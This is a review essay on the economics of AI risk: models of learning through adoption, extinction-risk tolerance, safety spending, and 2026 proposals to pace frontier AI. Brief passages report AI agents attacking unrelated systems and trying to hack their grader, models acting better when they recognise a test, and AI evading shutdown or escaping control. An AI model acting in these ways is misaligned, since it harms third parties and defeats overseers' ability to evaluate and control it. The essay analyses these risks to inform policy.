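Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that society learns whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. The model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit of b per unit in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage of d. If society adopts AI in a fraction x of its possible uses in the first period, it discovers any harm with probability x.

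Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If no evidence is coming, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. The table shows how much AI society should adopt in the first period under different assumptions. If AI is harmful, the laboratory in the table has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the harm, whether or not anyone uses AI.

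| First-period adoption | 20 per cent chance of harm | 28 per cent | 35 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | All | None | None |
| Laboratory evidence, reversible adoption | All | None | None |
| Laboratory evidence, permanent adoption | None | None | None |
| Evidence from use, reversible adoption | All | All | All |
| Evidence from use, permanent adoption | 69 per cent | 42 per cent | None |

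If society can reverse adoption, the need to learn through use speeds adoption up. At a 28 per cent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.12 on average in the first period. But there is a 72 per cent chance that AI proves safe, and society then gains 0.9 in the second period, which is worth 0.65 on average. Early adoption is an experiment that pays for itself as long as the chance of harm is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), where β is the weight on the second period. Here that is 39 per cent. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61 per cent, but the payoffs in the draft give 39.)

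If adoption is permanent, the effect of expecting to learn more depends on what society would otherwise have done. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, society would have adopted AI everywhere, but the prospect of learning makes it hold some uses back so that it can act on bad news. At 28 per cent, it would have adopted no AI, but now adopts some in order to learn. Above about 29 per cent, adopting AI in order to learn is not worthwhile.

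Laboratory evidence never speeds up adoption in this model, and it delays irreversible adoption. Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI may make students less motivated by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial might detect only the loss of motivation.

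### The theorem when restraint costs information

The same change can be made to the model of the toxic product. Let s be the chance that researchers obtain evidence before the second period, and suppose it rises with early consumption, c1. The best c1 then satisfies

u′(c1) + s′(c1) · [V<sub>news</sub> − V<sub>none</sub>] = s · K<sub>news</sub> + (1 − s) · K<sub>none</sub>.

V is expected future satisfaction and K is the marginal cost of early consumption, each with and without news. Gollier and colleagues' theorem concerns the right side, where news raises the marginal cost if relative risk aversion, γ, is below 1 and lowers it if γ is above 1. The second term on the left is new and represents the value of making evidence slightly more likely. This value is never negative, so the term favours more early consumption whatever γ is.

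Take the earlier numerical example and suppose that each unit of early consumption adds 2 percentage points to the chance of evidence.

| Early consumption, c1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| News arrives whatever people consume | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| News comes only from consumption | 31.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 |

When γ is 0.5, the prospect of free news is a strong reason for restraint, but it becomes a strong reason to consume if people have to consume the product to get the news. Making the residue permanent does not restore the case for restraint. With a permanent residue and γ at 1, early consumption is about 12 when people must consume to get the news, compared with 4.3 when the news is free.

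The amount of evidence that would arrive without any use matters more than whether use adds to it. Suppose γ is 0.5, the chance of news is 90 per cent even with no consumption, and each unit consumed adds 0.2 percentage points. Early consumption is then 6.2, still below the 10.0 people would choose if they expected no news. The condition De Lara and Gilotte proved also covers this kind of learning, but here the value of the evidence can rise with c1 instead of falling.

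### Testing on a few users before release

Society may not need to adopt a technology widely to learn about its risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model in which a developer can first release an AI system to a limited group. The chance of obtaining useful evidence in this model rises steeply with the first few users and then levels off. Suppose a test on 10 per cent of the population would certainly produce evidence, and that for smaller tests the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of testers. A test on 2.5 per cent of the population then has a 50 per cent chance of producing evidence, and a test on 0.1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance.

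When full release looks too risky, some testing is always worthwhile because the first testers reveal so much, provided that the test has no fixed cost and its result could change the decision. The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected future gain per person from acting on the evidence to the expected loss per test user. If this ratio is 0.1, the planner should test on 2.5 per cent of the population, and halving the ratio to 0.05 reduces the best test size to a quarter of that.

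Developers choose larger tests than the planner would, and sometimes skip testing, because they bear little of the harm and tend to think it less likely. A tax equal to the harm would correct this if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm. A tax on expected harm would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the size of the test and then use the results to decide whether to approve a full release. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

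They report that when they first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

The argument for testing assumes that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which the second period has no weight, so a test is worthless and the regulator should just compare expected benefits with expected harm. This is too strict, because a permanent release to a few users can still inform the decision about everyone else, as it does in Gans's model, if the harm stays with those users. Such a limited release would not help with an AI model that anyone could copy and pass on.

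### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. Evidence about whether the technology is good or bad may arrive as time passes, as the scale increases, or both. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gives more weight to gains and less to losses than society does. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

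The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. It forbids the firm to exceed that path but charges nothing for staying below it. The limit for each period depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

In Gans's example, with permanent adoption and a 20 per cent chance of harm, the regulator would cap first-period adoption at 69 per cent. It would then lift the cap if no harm appeared, or allow no further adoption if harm did. Suppose the firm bears only a third of society's net loss. Without a cap, it would adopt AI everywhere at once, which is worth 0.38 to society on average. With the cap, a firm that knows no more than the regulator would adopt up to the cap at once, which is worth 0.43.

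The firm may know more than the regulator. If it learns before starting that the technology is harmful, it stays out, because it would lose money too. Society then avoids a harm that the regulator could not have foreseen, and the average outcome rises to 1.27. The worst-case guarantee rests on the same idea. A firm that is keener on the technology than society is will hold back only when society has at least as much reason to, so the regulator never does worse than it would by controlling the technology itself. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know no more than the regulator does.

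Other rules can offer the same guarantee, such as the same cap with a bonus for firms that reach it. But a firm with private bad news could carry on to earn the bonus, so the regulator would later do better to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the full guarantee that gives the regulator no such reason to change course. Tightening or relaxing the cap in response to evidence is not a change of course, since the rule requires it. In an earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), they recommended a fixed tax and a hard limit on experiments.

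The guarantee does not cover a firm that is more cautious than society, which may go too slowly, because a cap cannot speed it up. The model has a single firm, so it leaves out races between firms. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the firm has scaled up and stop it at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They add that a slower pace can give people time to make the technology safer, which would lower the best cap further if harms are harder to repair at a larger scale.

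### AI evidence that needs stronger systems

Researchers can gather some evidence about AI just by spending more time studying systems that already exist. METR concluded in November 2026 that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The models had not changed since July, but outsiders had examined them. Fithian's finding about short tasks came from a statistical analysis of how models perform on METR's tasks. METR could also learn more by paying people to attempt the long tasks for which it has only estimated how long humans take. Researchers could still gather all of this evidence during a pause in development, and they would have time to gather more of it before the next system arrived.

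Other evidence requires a more capable system. In Anthropic's test of Claude's research judgement, further study of the November 2025 model could have helped forecast the higher score in April 2026, but it could not have replaced testing the later model. The same is true of METR's 27-hour time horizon. Evaluators who want to know whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down can test only existing models.

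Anthropic did not have to release a model to the public to run its research test. A rule that delays release therefore loses little evidence about what AI can do, but one that delays training loses a lot. Delaying release does lose a lot of evidence about how AI affects students or the labour market, because that evidence depends on many people using a system for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for evidence that depends on both time and use. They also allow later findings to change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, a model's good test results would be less reassuring if evaluators later discovered that it behaves better when it recognises a test.

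Testing a system before release is a low-risk way to learn about it only if the system is harmless while its developers build and test it. If an AI could escape its developers' control during training, the experiment would expose everyone to the full danger, just as the small pilot risked the whole loss.

### What scaling has taught so far

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the request premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, whom Guerreiro and colleagues quote, accepts that the risks are real but thinks the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

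People learned real lessons, many of which they could not have learned without the stronger models. But a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking, because a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe ends well 19 times in 20. The absence of a disaster so far is also weak evidence of safety if disasters take a long time to arrive. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the time since the letter without a disaster lowers a 20 per cent chance of danger only to about 17 per cent.

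A more basic objection is that the next system may be dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not. The AI 2027 group expects controls that work on weaker AI to fail against superintelligence. If so, success with weaker systems is little evidence that superintelligence can be controlled. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes dangerous at one of the next ten steps in capability, with each step equally likely. Each step then has a 2 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. After five safe steps, the chance that AI becomes dangerous at one of the remaining steps has fallen to 11 per cent, but the chance that it does so at the next step has risen slightly, to 2.2 per cent.

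The safe record would be more reassuring if danger grew gradually, because weaker systems would then have shown milder versions of the same faults. Small steps, with enough time to test after each one, would let developers look for those faults and stop when they became serious. If danger instead appears suddenly at some threshold, smaller steps do not make AI less likely to cross it on the way to a given level of capability. They can still limit how far beyond the threshold the first dangerous system is, which helps if a slightly dangerous system is easier to contain than a very dangerous one.

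## Weighing economic growth against extinction

In the toxic product model, harm is measured in lost consumption, and the people harmed survive and can adjust. Extinction ends consumption, so comparing prudence with risk aversion no longer settles how much prevention to do. The answer depends mainly on how much people value extra consumption compared with being alive, and on what they believe the average chance of extinction is.

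### When only the average probability counts

Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a measure would halve the chance of extinction. If that chance is known to be 10 per cent, the measure raises expected value from 90 to 95. If the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 20 per cent, the measure adds either 0 or 10, which again averages 5. A planner who decides once, expects no new information and maximises expected utility should give up the same amount for the measure in both cases.

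Expected utility here is (1 − p)U, where p is the chance of extinction and U is the value of surviving. This is linear in p, so only the average of p matters. Risk aversion affects U but does not change that linearity. A wider present spread in p around the same average is therefore no reason for more or less prevention.

Spread does matter if the planner will learn the true risk before deciding. If the measure costs 6, it isn't worth buying without news, but a planner who learns that the risk is 20 per cent should buy it. If it costs 4, a planner without news always buys it, while one who expects news in time waits and buys it only half the time. Spread also matters to a planner who is averse to ambiguity and so gives the higher estimate extra weight.

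Uncertainty about an annual risk also matters, because the chance of surviving many years is not linear in that risk. A risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent, the average risk is the same, but the chance of surviving is 57 per cent.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk society should accept for the growth that AI could bring. In the simplest version, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance δ of extinction. The planner chooses T to maximise

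e^(−δT) · u(c), where c = c0·e^(gT),

and stops when v(c) = g/δ. Here v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000.

Jones uses the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1. He gives death a utility of 0 and chooses the constant ū so that v equals 6 today. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so v rises, and it rises faster when γ is high. With growth of 10 per cent a year and an annual risk of 1 per cent, the planner stops when v reaches 10.

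| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 per cent |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner does not start the AI at any of these values of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

Uncertainty about the annual risk makes this planner less cautious. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent, and no further evidence will arrive, a planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for 5 years instead of 4.5. A planner with γ = 1 never stops, because there is an even chance that the AI is harmless and logarithmic utility has no upper limit.

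In a second model, the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when it is adopted. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2. Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited, and one that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| What the AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
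|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Life is worth 6 now and cannot be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Unlimited consumption would therefore add at most 1, a seventh of the new total. In present-value terms, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the extra gain is at most one fourteenth of the total, or 7.1 per cent.

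This limit does not apply to longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year richer. For γ of 2 or more, the planner's tolerance for risk therefore depends much more on how AI affects medicine than on how it affects growth. Part of the effect arises because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean more people, and the planner counts all of them. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would accept less risk than the table shows.

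### Stricter limits and the value of life

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much stricter limits with a similar model. They consider AI that can do all valuable work and eventually takes over the main decisions. Extinction follows if its goals are wrong from the start, or if they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The total risk is 19 per cent if there is an even chance that such AI arrives, that it then takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are not, that it cannot be corrected later.

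In their main case, the takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and γ is 1.5. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (This is the figure in their table; one passage in the text has 0.0028 per cent.) If extinction is instead certain but delayed, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction is at least 196 years away.

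Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because they value life more highly. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results are consistent with present consumption being about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of 6 years of consumption.

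| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

People's actual choices about safety and pay support a figure near 6, not one in the hundreds or thousands. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends on valuing life much more highly than most people seem to value their own.

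They also estimate that, with γ = 1 and a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, society would give up 87.5 per cent of its consumption in every future year to remove the risk. This is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30 per cent growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so society would reach each level of consumption about seven years later than it otherwise would.

### Why a high γ can favour both caution and early use

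For Jones's planner, a γ above 1 is a reason to refuse large gambles with extinction. In the theorem of Gollier and colleagues, a γ above 1 makes the prospect of learning more later a reason for less early prevention. The two results are compatible because Jones's is about how much extinction risk to accept, while the theorem is about how expecting new information changes early prevention.

Jones asks whether extra consumption is worth a given chance of extinction. The answer depends on the level of utility, including the constant ū, because it requires comparing a richer life with no life. Gollier's result concerns how the prospect of new information changes the value of having a little more wealth later. That change depends only on how utility varies with consumption, so adding a constant to utility makes no difference.

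Jones's second model can also include news about the risk. Suppose the risk of adopting AI is equally likely to be 0 or 8 per cent, and AI brings 10 per cent growth but no medical gains. With γ = 2, the average risk of 4 per cent is below the limit of 4.9 per cent, so a planner who expects no news adopts AI at once. If researchers will discover the true risk while society waits, the planner should wait, even if the discovery takes 25 years, and adopt AI only if it proves safe.

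With γ close to 1, the limit is 35 per cent, so the planner would adopt AI whatever the researchers found and has no reason to wait. In this example, a higher γ therefore makes expected learning a stronger reason for restraint, the opposite of its effect in the theorem. Waiting has option value because extinction is irreversible, and a planner with a high γ is more likely to face a decision that the findings could change. Medical gains weaken this reason for waiting. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit for γ = 2 is 29 per cent, and the findings would again not change the planner's decision.

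A society with γ = 2 can therefore consistently refuse a 5 per cent risk of extinction and use more of a suspect product while it waits for a study, provided the worst the product can do is make people poorer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If society is going to develop AI, it still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP a year. This is the most that removing the whole risk could be worth to people alive today. The calculation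 leaves out future generations.

Jones's model adds the effectiveness of the spending. If society spends a share s of GDP each year, the extinction risk is

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αs).

Here δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In the main case δ0 is 1 per cent, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The danger comes after ten years, when the remaining life of an average person is worth about 122 years of consumption after discounting. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for those ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

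That budget fails its own cost-benefit test because it costs 1.58 years of consumption over ten years, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.41 of a year. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but includes the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. The last column of the table includes the cost of all ten years.

| Extinction risk without spending | Jones's formula | Counting ten years of cost |
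|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

Spending now becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those figures should still favour a very large budget.

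The zeros in the table also depend on how much the first dollars achieve. In the formula they are barely more effective than later ones, although researchers would presumably fund the best projects first. Spending 0.1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs a hundredth of a year's consumption, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 12,000. In a simpler calculation, Jones assumes that 1 per cent more spending always lowers the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level. With a 1 per cent risk, optimal spending is then 1.8 per cent of GDP a year, or about 0.2 per cent if the spending has to continue for ten years. The lower figure would be roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

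Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The simulations also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. When the risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average was 20.7 per cent. These figures have the same problem with costs. Counting the cost of every year of spending would reduce most of the budgets to zero when the risk is at most 2 per cent.

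The average of 8.1 per cent comes from simulations that each find the best budget for a planner who already knows the risk, so it would be the wrong budget for an uncertain planner even if the costs were correct. With the corrected costs, a planner who faces an even chance of a 0 or 20 per cent risk should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP, the same as for a sure 10 per cent risk. If the planner learned the true risk before setting the budget, the right amount would be either nothing or 23.2 per cent, an average of 11.6 per cent. The prospect of learning lowers average spending in this example, but it can also raise it. A sure 2 per cent risk justifies no spending, but a planner who will learn whether the risk is 0 or 4 per cent spends about 6 per cent of GDP if it is 4 per cent.

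### Whether faster growth raises the total risk

Jones assumes in his models that the world without AI is safe from extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, stopping progress means facing today's risk forever, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.

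Suppose the next stage of technological development would take 100 years at the present pace, with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and would lead to a safe world. The chance of reaching that world is 61 per cent at the present pace, 78 per cent at twice the pace and 37 per cent at half the pace. But if technology never leads to a safe world, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace.

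Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to think the world will eventually become safe. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable, so they give up more consumption for protection. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have. According to a 2020 comment on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that an early draft treats policy as if the whole world made one collective decision. This objection is especially strong for AI, because competing companies and states bear only part of the danger they create.

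The argument also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. Faster technological progress then raises the total risk and can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Accelerating AI without also accelerating safety research and regulation would resemble this case.

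Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 per cent risk have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, however quickly they are run. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, there is a safest speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the revised paper stating that this speed is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. Suppose the annual risk from development grows with the square of the speed and is now four times the annual risk from existing technology. The safest speed is then half the present speed, and at a quarter of the present speed the total risk would be the same as at the present speed.

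In that revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress permanently, but it doesn't show that AI is developing too slowly, because the safest speed depends on how much of the danger comes from haste.

Existing dangers raise the amount of AI risk worth accepting if AI would remove them. Suppose the world without AI faces an extra 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction that successful AI would eliminate. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, the highest acceptable AI risk then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could also increase such dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

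### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligent medicine would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies about 1,400 years left. Launching at once therefore raises their life expectancy if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

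This limit is far above Jones's, mainly because life expectancy rises 35-fold instead of doubling and Bostrom does not at first discount distant years. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year lowers the limit from 97 to 44 per cent. Diminishing returns to longer life, measured by a curvature parameter, also lower it. If people's lifespans were exactly 40 or 1,400 years, the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom takes from health economics would lower the limit only from 97 to 93 per cent. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 per cent.

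Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let m0 be the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m1 the later rate of 1/1,400, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of a launch. To maximise life expectancy, society should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

This is about 19 per cent if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and about 3 per cent if it removes half.

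| Best delay | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| Initial risk 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Initial risk 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Initial risk 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can favour an immediate launch because waiting achieves so little. Under the model, society should then accept an immediate 50% chance of extinction. This conclusion depends heavily on giving no weight to people not yet born. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but notes that he found in an earlier paper that counting them can justify very long delays if the delays make extinction less likely.

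In a fuller version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the actual system. Bostrom therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which the paper calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument assumes, as some of the adoption models do, that the most useful evidence comes only from the technology itself. It also requires that the finished system be safe to study and that its developers be willing to stop, and neither is assured when several companies are racing.

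Bostrom also adds safety tests. The planner starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. Riskier systems are more likely to fail a test. A single test at the start lowers the average to about 20 per cent if the system passes and raises it to about 80 per cent if it fails. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year and no further tests follow, the best delay is about six months after a pass and 14 years after a failure. Without the test, the best delay is 9.4 years, the same as for a known 50 per cent risk.

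## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

Bostrom's planner decides alone when to launch superintelligence and how long to pause first. Real AI companies compete with each other, and in 2026 people inside and outside them began proposing rules to slow them all down. They called this "pacing the frontier", where the frontier is the most capable existing AI systems.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP, an American think tank. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development that AI itself carries out. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

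### What the proposals would require

A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies.

| Rule | Example | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains or improves a model |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for safety research | How each company uses its computing power |
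| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only nine months after its training ends | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Each company may cause at most a 1 per cent existential risk per month | The risk itself |

The group would begin with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and then move to one of the next two rules. Under the second rule, companies would have to publish their safety research. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, but a company gains little advantage from a discovery it must share with its competitors.

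The group considers the risk cap the best of the four if competent assessors run it, but also the most open to political abuse. Fixed shares of computing power mostly add time early on, when AI is less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. The group admits that its example cap is very high; American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. All its members wanted aggressive pacing to start by the time of the Automated Coder, but they disagreed about whether it should start immediately.

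In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was alarmed that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

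Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, because current models show how training can go wrong. In the terms of the adoption models, he believes researchers can now learn much by waiting that they could once learn only by building.

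On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also pace the frontier as a whole and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

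Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

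Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a critical level. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, whereas six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version could therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

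### Who should set the pace

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, opposes giving the government this role. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thinks the companies are free to slow down on their own, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

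Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. But a company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage bears at most a tenth of the loss, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Like the tax on actual harm that Guerreiro and colleagues considered, liability also does little to deter an optimistic developer, because it takes effect only after the harm.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies towards danger but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's stated position is close to this. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

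The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's September essay, and a White House accord has since recommended placing evaluators inside companies across the industry. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic.

### Why slowing down can add risk

Even a government that wanted to set the pace would need to know whether slower is safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's terms to distinguish two sources of danger. State risk comes from operating a model and builds up with every month of use. Step risk comes from creating a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Step risk depends on how far AI advances, regardless of how long that takes.

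Suppose AI will improve in ten steps, each with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that operating AI adds another 2 per cent every month. At one step a month, the total risk is 33 per cent. At one step every two months, it is 45 per cent, because the steps are as dangerous as before and people spend twice as long operating AI. If safety researchers use the extra time to halve each of these risks, the total falls to 26 per cent. In this example, slowing down reduces the total risk only if it lets researchers cut the individual risks by more than a third.

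In Gan's main scenario, the minimum shares of computing power raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Limiting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points. That rule slows progress most near the end, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and companies then move through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that fast steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. If they are, the computing power accumulated during the pause could make the pause harmful.

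### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a cap and that AI will not arrive so late that a rival country gets ahead. Gan asks whether anyone can promise both without knowing how much safety research reduces the danger.

In the scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The regulator may delay each level of capability by up to 12 months, so the transition can take at most 30 months. The cap is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 per cent for all three combined.

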